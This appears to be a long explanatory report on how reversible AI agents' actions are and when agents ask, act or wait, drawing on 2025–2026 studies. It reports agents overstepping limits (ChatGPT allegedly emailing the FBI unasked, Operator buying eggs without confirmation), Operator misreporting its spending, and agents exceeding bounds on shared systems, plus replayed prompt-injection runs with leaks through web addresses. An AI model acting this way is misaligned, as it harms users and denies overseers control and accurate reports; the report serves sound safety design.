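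The breakdown is more worrying than the overall figure. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking. In the final ratings, Sufi kept only one there and moved fifteen to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see the change and who could reverse it, and an agent often can't check either. Before letting an agent rely on a claim that an action is restorable, a deployer should therefore test that claim in its own system.

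### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Such classes might let an agent interrupt less often by asking only about actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent did ordinary tasks in 1,209 runs, and in the other 949 it read material containing planted malicious instructions. Without rerunning the agent, the researchers went through its recorded calls and counted how often each policy would have paused for approval.

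The paper's own policy used the classes and added a rule about leaks. Once the agent had read data, any call that could send information outside counted as class R4 unless the destination was on an approved list. The other policies had the agent ask either before every call that writes something or only before calls that looked severe.

| Policy | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 |
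|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes with the leak rule | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes led to nine more questions than the policy of asking before every write, though both policies averaged about 1.6 questions per run. All 11 extra harmful actions were caught because the classes treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data in the address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the policy caught 18 actions, the same as asking before every write. The 29 harmful actions also represent only some of the 47 successful attacks, because the researchers couldn't link the rest to a specific action.

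Saving a copy before a change could in principle move the change to R1, so the agent wouldn't have to pause for approval. In the replay, this was possible for 15 of 59 additions to files, and only one of those 15 came from an ordinary run, so most pauses remained. The replay can't show whether people would have approved the right calls, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Why restoring a snapshot can erase a colleague's work

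Suppose the agent saves a copy of the shared price letter, then changes the percentage in the letter at ten o'clock. At eleven Luis adds a paragraph about delivery days. At noon Dana tells the agent to undo its change, and the agent restores the saved copy. This brings back the old percentage but deletes Luis's paragraph, because the copy holds the whole file as it was before ten. If the agent checks its work by comparing the file with the copy, it won't detect the loss, because the two will match.

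Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with test files in four text formats. They compared three ways to undo an agent's edit:

- *Restoring the whole copy* worked when nobody had touched the file since. It erased the later work in every test where somebody had.
- *Restoring the copy only if the file was unchanged* never erased later work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever there had been a later edit.
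- *A three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit when the later work was in a separate paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, it stopped and left the file alone.

The third method would have saved Luis's paragraph, but if he had rewritten the sentence containing the percentage, a person would have had to choose between the versions. These tests covered one writer at a time, so they don't show what happens if Luis is typing while the agent restores the file.

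### Git, databases and browser drafts

Programmers use Git to record the history of their files in steps called commits. Waghmare and Sufi undid an agent's commit with a soft reset, a standard command that moves the history back without changing the working files. After an ordinary commit, this restored the earlier state exactly. When the agent had committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. When another contributor had committed after the agent, going back one step removed that contributor's commit from the history instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on disk.

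In another test, a programmer had marked only some of the changes in a file for the next commit, and the agent cleared that selection. Adding the file again selected all of its changes, so the programmer's partial selection was lost. The text of every file survived in these tests, but the undo lost information about how far someone had got in their work.

In databases, an agent can usually undo the creation of a table by deleting it, but if a colleague has added a row in the meantime, that row is deleted too. One tool committed each update before returning, so the usual rollback command could no longer undo it. When the old value had been recorded, a more careful command restored it and preserved a colleague's change to another row. If the colleague had changed the same row, the command left the newer value in place.

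The researchers also typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored the contents of a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but in Safari the box was empty. All three browsers lost unsaved drafts in a rich text editor, the kind with buttons for bold and lists. When the page saved every keystroke in the browser, the full draft returned in all three. A page that had saved only the first edit often returned only that edit.

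An agent that closes a tab to tidy up may destroy an unsent letter without calling any tool named "delete". The researchers labelled closing a tab R3, but in the tests the result depended on the page and the browser. They chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results are weak evidence of how often recovery fails in everyday use. The browser comparison is also rough, since the browsers ran under different settings.

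### Sending

Sending an email gives the recipient a copy that the sender doesn't control. Gmail can delay sending a message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it, and Outlook can remove delivered messages from mailboxes in the same organisation. Neither would help Dana once the price letter had reached her customers' mailboxes. She could send a correction, but 1,200 customers would have both figures.

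How much a correction helps depends on the mistake. If the letter says 6% and Dana settles on 5%, most customers will be pleased with the second email, but if she settles on 8%, some will hold her to the 6%. Both cases have the same R4 label, so an agent also needs to consider severity.

In September 2026 a Reddit user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without being asked. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) traces the story's spread to screenshots that another person shared on X. They appear to show ChatGPT admitting to the action, but no independent evidence confirms that the email was sent. If it was, the user could send an explanation, but the FBI would decide what to do with the first email.

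Another user reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had put three lawyers in one email thread. If the report is accurate, each lawyer could see that the other two were involved, and deleting the thread from the user's own mailbox would not change that. The harm would have come from the list of recipients, however well the email was worded.

Agents can now reach this commit point without human approval. Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages this way if the user enables it, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026). In August the OECD listed this in its monitor as a potential risk and knew of no actual incident.

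### Publishing

Dana can usually restore an old web page within minutes, and many website editors keep earlier versions, but she can't make visitors forget the new one. If her agent publishes the 6% price on Tuesday and she removes it ten minutes later, the publication is fully undone only if nobody saw the price in between. On a small firm's site that is quite possible, and she may be able to tell from the visitor log.

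Each visit to the page lowers the chance that Dana can fully undo the mistake. Search engines and web archives may also copy the page, and she would have to ask them to remove it. A customer may order at the wrong price, which Dana would then have to honour or renegotiate. Publishing on a quiet site is therefore nearly reversible in the first few minutes, but after a few busy hours it is about as hard to undo as sending a message.

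### Deploying

Deploying software means putting a new version into service. The team can usually switch back quickly for as long as it keeps the previous version. Switching back restores only the program and doesn't undo what the new version did while it was running.

An agent that calls a deployment reversible because there is a rollback button overlooks the deployment's other effects. Suppose Dana's agent deploys a change to the ordering system that raises every price by 60% instead of 6%. Rolling back corrects the price of the next order, but Dana must still refund customers who overpaid, and she can't recall their receipts. If the new version also rearranged the database, the old version may not be able to read it.

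### Paying

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking OpenAI's early web agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. He logged it in to grocery services with saved credit cards, then left the computer. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest was delivery, fees and a tip. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

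OpenAI's safeguards should have made Operator ask Fowler before making the purchase. The company said that it had made a mistake and promised stricter confirmation. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert, and Operator's own report gave the total as $19.68. A user who wants a refund should therefore not rely on the agent's account of what it spent. OpenAI already had reason to expect such failures. Keegan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer* that Operator had made consequential mistakes, some involving emails to the wrong person, in 13% of early tests.

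Whether the buyer can recover the money depends on how the agent paid and who received it. A shop may cancel an order it hasn't yet filled. US law gives credit card holders 60 days to dispute a billing error after the first statement that shows it, but it is less clear whether an agent's purchase counts as unauthorised when the customer gave the agent the login. On ACH, the US network that carries most payroll payments, a sender has five banking days to ask to reverse a payment of the wrong amount, but the recipient may have spent the money by then. A wire transfer is normally final. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) warns that agents with cryptocurrency tools can cause immediate and irreversible losses.

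Whether Dana can get back money from her $4,800 payment depends heavily on who receives it. If it goes to Hartwell, a supplier who wants her business, she can expect the extra $600 back. The same tool call with a different account number would send the money to the new account on a forged invoice, and she may lose all of it.

### Deleting

Deletion is among the easiest of these actions to undo in many consumer services. Gmail and Google Drive keep deleted items for 30 days, and users can restore them without help during that time. In a company account, an administrator can usually recover Gmail messages for a further 25 days. But a delete command in a terminal generally skips the bin, as do many database tools. Recovery then depends on a backup, which often belongs to another team and lacks any work done since it was made.

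The time limit is a weakness when an agent works unattended. In the public incident record that Vogel cites, the median time to discovery was 70 days, longer than Google's two periods combined. Some owners may notice sooner, but a 30-day bin helps only those who check it. If the agent deletes Luis's "price letter v2" as clutter, he may not miss the file until the next price rise.

| Action | What the principal can recover | Whose help it needs | For how long |
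|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | The message, before delivery; afterwards only a correction | The recipient, after delivery | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail |
| Publishing | The old page, but not what readers learned | Search engines and archives, for copies | Until someone sees the page |
| Deploying | The old version, but not the effects of the new one | Whoever runs the system, and affected users | While the team keeps the old version |
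| Paying | Sometimes the money | The recipient, the bank or the card company | From no time for a wire to 60 days for a US card dispute |
| Deleting | The item, if a bin or backup holds it | Nobody at first, then an administrator | Often 30 days |

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of actions by AI agents that customers built on the company's models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call from its context.

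Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude also couldn't see everything that affects recovery, such as whether a customer kept backups. Some of the calls may have come from tests that sent no real emails or payments.

The sample counts calls, so long programming jobs with hundreds of small file edits weigh heavily in it. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. An agent like Dana's, which writes to customers and pays suppliers, probably takes an irreversible step more often than once in 125 calls. Rarity is also a poor measure of harm. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 on Anthropic's ten-point risk scale, among the highest of any group of actions.

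The share may have risen since. Stein studied 177,436 agent tools and found that tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads, between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files. But Anthropic's sample ends before Muse reached the public and before Claude could send Gmail messages unattended.

If the 0.8% figure were right for a particular agent, a harness that asked before every irreversible call would rarely interrupt. But those calls are hard to identify in advance. In the ordinary runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, their policy paused on 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or more than one in five. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because those runs were mostly customer service tasks and the policy also asked about actions that somebody could have put right afterwards. Still, a cautious harness that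 can't tell whether a change is recoverable will ask far more often than irreversible actions occur.

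## When to act, ask or wait

An agent that knows an action is irreversible still has to decide whether asking is worth the interruption. That depends on how likely the agent is to have misread the instruction, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the person would notice the mistake when asked.

By Thursday morning the price letter is ready, with the 6% figure in it, and Dana has read it. She writes, "Great, let's get this out today." The agent takes this as an order to send the letter to all 1,200 customers. The agent is probably right, but "let's" could also mean that Dana plans to phone her largest customer first and then send the letter herself.

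### The calculation

Let *p* be the chance that the agent has read the instruction correctly, and *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong reading. If the agent acts at once, its expected loss (the average over many similar cases) is (1 − *p*)*L*.

Asking has a cost, *c*, mainly the principal's time. It also leaves some risk, because people sometimes approve a request without reading it. Let *d* be the chance that the principal catches an error when asked. The expected cost of asking is then *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L*. Comparing this with the cost of acting at once gives a simple rule:

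*Ask when d(1 − p)L is greater than c.*

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. Sometimes the answer will arrive without a question, so the agent can wait. If *w* is the loss from the delay, waiting is better than acting when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *w*. This condition doesn't include *d* because Dana supplies the answer herself instead of checking the agent's guess.

Suppose the agent is 98% sure of its reading. Sending the letter too early would cost Dana $400 in corrections, phone calls and a discount for an offended customer. Answering a question would take her about 45 seconds, which costs $0.50 at $40 an hour. Her calendar shows a call with the largest customer at two o'clock, after which she will say what she wants. Holding the letter until then would cost $3.

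| Case | Act now | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana always catches an error (*d* = 1) | $8.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Dana rarely catches one (*d* = 0.05) | $8.00 | $8.10 | $3.00 |
| *d* = 1, but an undo cuts *L* to $20 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $3.00 |

If Dana reads the question carefully, asking is clearly worth it, and the agent should skip the question only if it is more than 99.875% sure. If she approves almost everything out of habit, the question costs $0.50 and prevents only $0.40 of loss. Sending the letter is still unsafe, because the expected loss of $8 remains. The agent should wait, find a question she is more likely to read, or reduce the loss from a mistake. If an undo limits that loss to $20, acting at once is better than asking, even if Dana would catch every mistake.

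The rule assumes that Dana never rejects a correct reading. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, models the answer as a noisy signal that can be wrong in either direction. If Dana's answers were wrong 5% of the time, an agent that always obeyed them would exceed its original 2% error rate. It could do better by weighing her answer against what it already knows, for example by following up on a surprising "no". The paper proves that a question that imposes a limited burden can improve an agent's decisions, but this is a mathematical result, not evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

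### Horvitz's thresholds

The idea is much older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program for scheduling meetings from email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the details for the user to check and save.

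Horvitz assigned a value between zero and one to each action, once for the case where the user wants the service and once for the case where the user doesn't. The program weights the two values by their probabilities and picks the action with the highest average. With some invented values, the method looks like this:

| Program's action | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.00 | 0.00 |
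| Ask | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If the user wants an appointment with probability *g*, the expected value is *g* for acting, 0.85 + 0.10*g* for asking, and 0.90 − 0.30*g* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when *g* is below 12.5%, asking is best between 12.5% and about 94%, and acting is best above that. If the user could easily dismiss an unwanted appointment, the value of creating one might rise from 0 to 0.5, which would lower the threshold for acting to 87.5%.

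LookOut's mistakes did little harm because the user still had to save the appointment. Horvitz also designed it to do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. Dana's agent could similarly load the letter and the customer list into the mail service and leave her to send it.

How disruptive a question is also depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz timed how long people read a message before they turned to their calendars, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this finding to delay its offers until the user was likely to be ready for them.

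*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. For each possible question, the model estimates how likely each answer is and how much it would improve the final choice. It then asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and the method kept asking about symptoms after a simple confidence threshold would have stopped.

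In a test that raised the penalty for each question in steps, the method did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties. At the highest, the best policy was to ask nothing.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the value of waiting when deciding whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is irreversible, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later. If they may learn more about its worth in the meantime, preserving it for now has an extra value, called quasi-option value. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average outcomes. Dana's letter has the same asymmetry, because she can hold it this morning and still send it this afternoon, but she can't take it back once she sends it.

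The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting gains nothing if no information will arrive, so an agent also needs to estimate *q*, the chance that the answer will arrive during the delay, and wait only when *q*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *w*. With $8 at risk and a delay that costs $3, *q* must be above 37.5%. The two o'clock call makes that likely. Without the call, Dana may think she has already given the order and have no reason to write again, so an agent that waited silently would leave the letter unsent.

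*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of what one learns by waiting from the net value of waiting. If Dana is certain to answer after her call, her answer is worth $8, but the delay costs $3, so the net value of waiting is $5. An agent that ignored the cost of delay would wait whenever it had any doubt.

### Whether agents ask at the right time

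Recent experiments suggest that agents ask too rarely, and often about the wrong things. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred several facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent needed all of these facts to complete the task, and could recover each one only by asking a simulated colleague about it.

Four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks when given every fact, but 5–39% when they had to ask for missing ones. On the programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These scores understate how well the agents asked questions, because missing one fact fails the whole task. An agent that found each of four gaps 61% of the time would find all four only about 14% of the time if the gaps were independent. Still, no model found more than 61% of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex found 14% of the gaps in the database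 tasks, and nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do what the user wanted, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Many gaps become visible only once the work is under way, so agents can't resolve them all by asking questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone.

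But some answers lose their value quickly. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left one fact out of each instruction and supplied it at a set point in the agent's work. On a set of short tool-use tasks, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the agent received the missing fact | The fact was the goal | The fact was an input, such as a data source |
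|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns its goal late has already done most of its work for the wrong purpose. It can often find a missing input by looking around, so an answer about an input stays useful for longer. A very late answer can do harm, perhaps because the agent has to rework what it has built. The samples were small, with as few as five combinations of model and task for some kinds of missing fact. The paper's general claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none doesn't fit all of its data. On programming tasks, telling the agent about a missing restriction 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%.

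In 100 sessions each where the models could decide when to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%, but halfway is far too late to ask about the goal.

Agents are also more likely to ask about what they need to finish a task than about what they are allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with a complete instruction and six versions that left something vague or missing. When the goal was missing, full answers to the agents' questions would have raised success from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the runs but broke a restriction in every one they finished. Full answers would have raised success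 from zero to only an estimated 3.2%, because the agents asked so rarely. The test's design partly explains this, since an agent has little reason to ask about a rule nobody has mentioned. But the estimated gain was just as small when the restrictions were vague rather than missing.

Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5–10.7% with the other three harnesses. A developer can therefore change how often an agent asks by changing the harness rather than the model.

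Models can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded it for the share of gaps it found. The per-question reward and penalty make asking worthwhile only when the agent is more than 25% sure that a question will help, which limits demands on the user's attention much as *c* does. After training, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it probably learned something more general than a list of good questions.

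### When the agent misjudges its own chances

The rule depends on a good estimate of *p*, and agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate the chance that each solution was right. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but it was right 22% of the time. The corresponding figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent may be better at judging its reading of a short email than its success at hard programming, but this would need to be tested.

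Suppose Dana's agent is right only 80% of the time when it reports 98%. The true expected loss from acting is $80. A question that catches just one error in twenty would save $4 on average and cost $0.50, but the agent would skip it. Overconfidence therefore makes an agent act too early, which is the more expensive error when *L* is large.

A developer can correct an agent's average estimate of its success by comparing past estimates with results. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates nearly eliminated the gap between its stated and actual success rates. But the model gave similar estimates to its good and bad solutions, and rescaling can't separate the two, so the agent would know that it often fails but not when to ask. Telling the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate seemed to help Gemini and Claude distinguish good solutions from bad ones, though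 the sample was too small to be sure.

Training may improve an agent's estimates more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent in a simulated household for accurately estimating its chance of failure, and its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for when a weaker model should hand its work to a stronger one, and proves a limit on the losses that depends on the accuracy of the weaker model's estimates. The paper does not establish whether current models' estimates are accurate enough.

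Until they are, a deployer can cap *p*. If the agent can never treat itself as more than 95% sure, asking an inattentive Dana prevents $1 of expected loss, so the question is worth asking. The cap will also make the agent ask some unnecessary questions about mistakes that would cost little, but each question costs only $0.50.

### When the loss is unknown or falls on someone else

Agents often can't tell how much harm a mistake would do, and they seem to make little use of the clues they have. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 instructions for maintaining software systems, varying how clearly each one specified the action, its target and the possible damage. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. The researchers had turned confirmations off and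 signalled the danger only in the wording, but a person who cared about the possible damage would still have held back more often when a shared or live system was at risk.

The agents asked more often when an instruction's target could be any of several objects, perhaps because "Which one?" is an easy question to form. When they acted without asking, they usually guessed badly. The share of actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% when the target was clearly named to 8.6% when it was vaguest.

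*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were hardly more likely to refuse or ask when a task would change something. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one it should refuse or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When they should have refused or asked, models did so in 63% of tasks that would change something and in 62% of those that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

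However, an agent needs to know only whether the loss *L* is above *c* divided by *d*(1 − *p*), not its exact size. For Dana's letter, that threshold is $25 if she reads the question carefully, and a mistaken email to 1,200 customers will almost certainly cost more. A deployer can also supply rough figures for each kind of action, so the agent doesn't have to infer them from the wording.

Losses to other people are a harder problem, because an agent that minimises Dana's losses may ignore them. If the letter reveals one customer's discount to another, most of the harm may fall on the first customer. The agent can add that harm to *L*, but asking Dana may not prevent it. She knows what she wants but may not know what would hurt her customers, so *d* is lower for this kind of error. It is also lower for errors that affect shared computer systems, where Ji and colleagues found the most overreach.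 Agents exceeded their bounds in 60% of runs that involved deployment and web traffic and 77% of those that involved shared infrastructure, compared with 38% or less elsewhere. There, the agent may need to ask whoever runs the system as well as the person who gave the instruction.

### When the decision isn't the agent's to make

The calculation can seem to justify ignoring the principal. If the agent had been 99.9% sure on Tuesday that Dana would settle on 6%, the expected loss from sending the letter that day would have been $0.40, less than the cost of asking her.

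But *p* is the chance that the agent has read her instruction correctly, not the chance that it can predict her choice. She had clearly told the agent to hold the email, so the chance that she had ordered it to send the email was close to zero.

One could instead try to include Dana's right to decide in *L* by putting a value on the harm of overruling her. That might work for the font of the letter, where she would probably accept a value of a few cents for the annoyance. But she may not accept any figure for decisions about her prices or her staff, and the agent would be choosing that figure. Emily's agent deleted only promotions, and she could still object that the choice was hers to make.

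It is better to apply the calculation only after ruling out what the principal has forbidden or reserved. Even then there is some trade-off, because the agent may be wrong about what Dana has authorised. If it sends the letter when it is 98% sure that she ordered it to, it accepts a 2% chance of overruling her. An agent that required certainty could hardly act at all, and agency law requires only a reasonable belief.

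The principal can decide how much of this risk to accept. LookOut's users could set its thresholds, and Dana could tell her agent always to check before a mass email, even when acting has the higher expected value. She should also be able to decline a question and have the agent proceed without an answer, an option that Dong and colleagues, whose method is built on expected gain, think users should have.

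## Instructions that arrive in parts or change during the task

Even when an agent asks Dana a good question, she may give only part of the answer, and she may change her mind an hour later. By then the agent may have written the letter, laid out the page or begun sending, so it has to decide how much of that work it can keep.

### Why people specify tasks gradually

Saying everything at once takes effort, so people leave out what they expect the listener to fill in or ask about. In 1949 the linguist George Zipf called this the principle of least effort. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites Zipf and a study of public chat logs that found minor and severe gaps in users' requests about equally often.

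People also may not know what they want until they see some of it. Dana may be happy with a 6% increase on Tuesday but change her mind when she reads in a draft that her largest customer's monthly bill will go from $2,500 to $2,650.

### Four kinds of change

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision replaces a wrong one, and a retraction removes a detail or limit the user no longer wants. A cancellation goes further and withdraws the whole task.

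Suppose Dana has told the agent to send the letter at 6%, with a free bag of coffee for anyone who replies. The agent has sent 300 of the 1,200 messages when she writes again.

| Dana's new message | Kind of change | The 900 unsent letters | The 300 sent letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mention the new boxes too" | Addition | Need one more sentence | Are still true, but incomplete |
| "Make it 5%" | Revision | Need a new percentage and new prices | Announce the wrong price |
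| "Leave out the free coffee" | Retraction | Need one sentence fewer | Contain an offer she may have to honour |
| "Stop, I'll phone everyone" | Cancellation | Stay unsent | Have already told customers |

The revision affects the most work because other figures depend on the percentage. A customer who pays $250 a month would pay $265 at 6% and $262.50 at 5%. If the letters quote each customer's new bill, an agent that only replaces "6%" with "5%" will send 900 letters with the wrong amounts. The pricing page will need the same correction.

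Retracting a limit usually does less damage than retracting a promise. If Dana had told the agent to skip customers who joined this year and then dropped that limit, the letters already sent would still be correct, and the agent would only need to send more.

After a cancellation, the agent should stop sending but keep the draft. Dana didn't ask it to delete anything, and she may want the wording for her phone calls. She also hasn't cancelled Friday's pricing page, since a later instruction replaces an earlier one only where they conflict.

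### When a request arrives in pieces

Laban and colleagues took about 600 complete instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. A language model split each instruction into pieces, and the researchers checked and edited the results. One arithmetic problem is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

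Fifteen models received every instruction in three forms: the original, the instruction split into pieces and listed in a single message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. In the third form, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Running each combination ten times produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Models' scores fell by an average of 39% when they received their instructions one piece at a time. GPT-4.1's success rate on tool calls fell from 95% to 63%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98% to 36%. Models kept 95% of their original score when they got the same pieces in one message, so the rewording of the instructions explains little of the loss.

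The models lost more consistency than ability. Their best runs scored only 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the loss appeared as soon as the request was split into two messages, and splitting it further made little difference.

Much of the trouble seems to start with premature answers. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and it often keeps its guesses after the user has supplied the real ones. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions. The timing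 figures are only a correlation, though, because the models chose when to answer.

The scoring also didn't account for the harm an agent could do by acting too early. A conversation counted as a success if the model eventually got the answer right, however many wrong answers came first. On the database and tool-call tasks, models usually attempted a full answer on the first turn, when they knew only the general aim. Those early tool calls did no harm because the researchers' software only scored them as text. In a live harness, a call like that could send Dana's letter with a guessed percentage.

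Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the pieces came one at a time, 65% when every message also repeated the earlier ones, and 77% when a final message restated the whole request. It scored 93% when given the original, undivided instruction. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model gather everything they've said into one message, then start a new conversation with that message. Similarly, a harness could gather Dana's wishes into one current list before a commit point, so that the agent can check the letter against it.

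### Retests on newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy, but less than older ones did. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found accuracy drops of up to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Laban suspects the losses would be larger with real users who change their minds, which the simulated users never did.

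In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran 627 of the split instructions on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. These are absolute drops, so they can't be compared directly with the 39% and 33%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the problem also persists when models can look up documents, partly because a search based on fragments of a question finds different documents.

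Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51% of the failures into successes but 15% of the successes into failures. Some of those changes would have happened on any second try, but in a small check with one open model, blanking the replies worked much better than just trying again. Blanking helped most with tool calls and hurt performance on programming tasks, where an earlier reply may contain code worth keeping. An agent therefore shouldn't discard all its earlier work whenever Dana adds a detail.

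Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that early guesses are a rational result of training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. They attribute models' failures in these conversations to a misunderstanding between user and model. A user who supplies another fragment without objecting to the model's guess may seem to confirm it. They argue that larger models and better training can't solve this, because the conversation lacks the information needed to settle what the user means. That is plausible for real users, and a good reason for an agent not to treat Dana's silence about a figure as approval. But it can't fully explain Laban's results, because the simulated user had normally supplied everything by the last turn.

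Training can close most of the gap, at least for small models and simple problems. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to hold back or ask for the missing detail until the request was complete, but this made them hold back too much. In a second stage, they gave the same model each problem both in one message and in pieces, and trained it to make its final answer to the split version more like the one it would have written with everything at once. On arithmetic, the trained models reached 92–100% of their single-message scores.

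### Changing a web task halfway

In Laban's conversations, the user only added information. Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench, released in April 2026, to test revisions and retractions as well. In its 165 tasks, agents click and type on working copies of a forum, a shop, a map site, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration pages.

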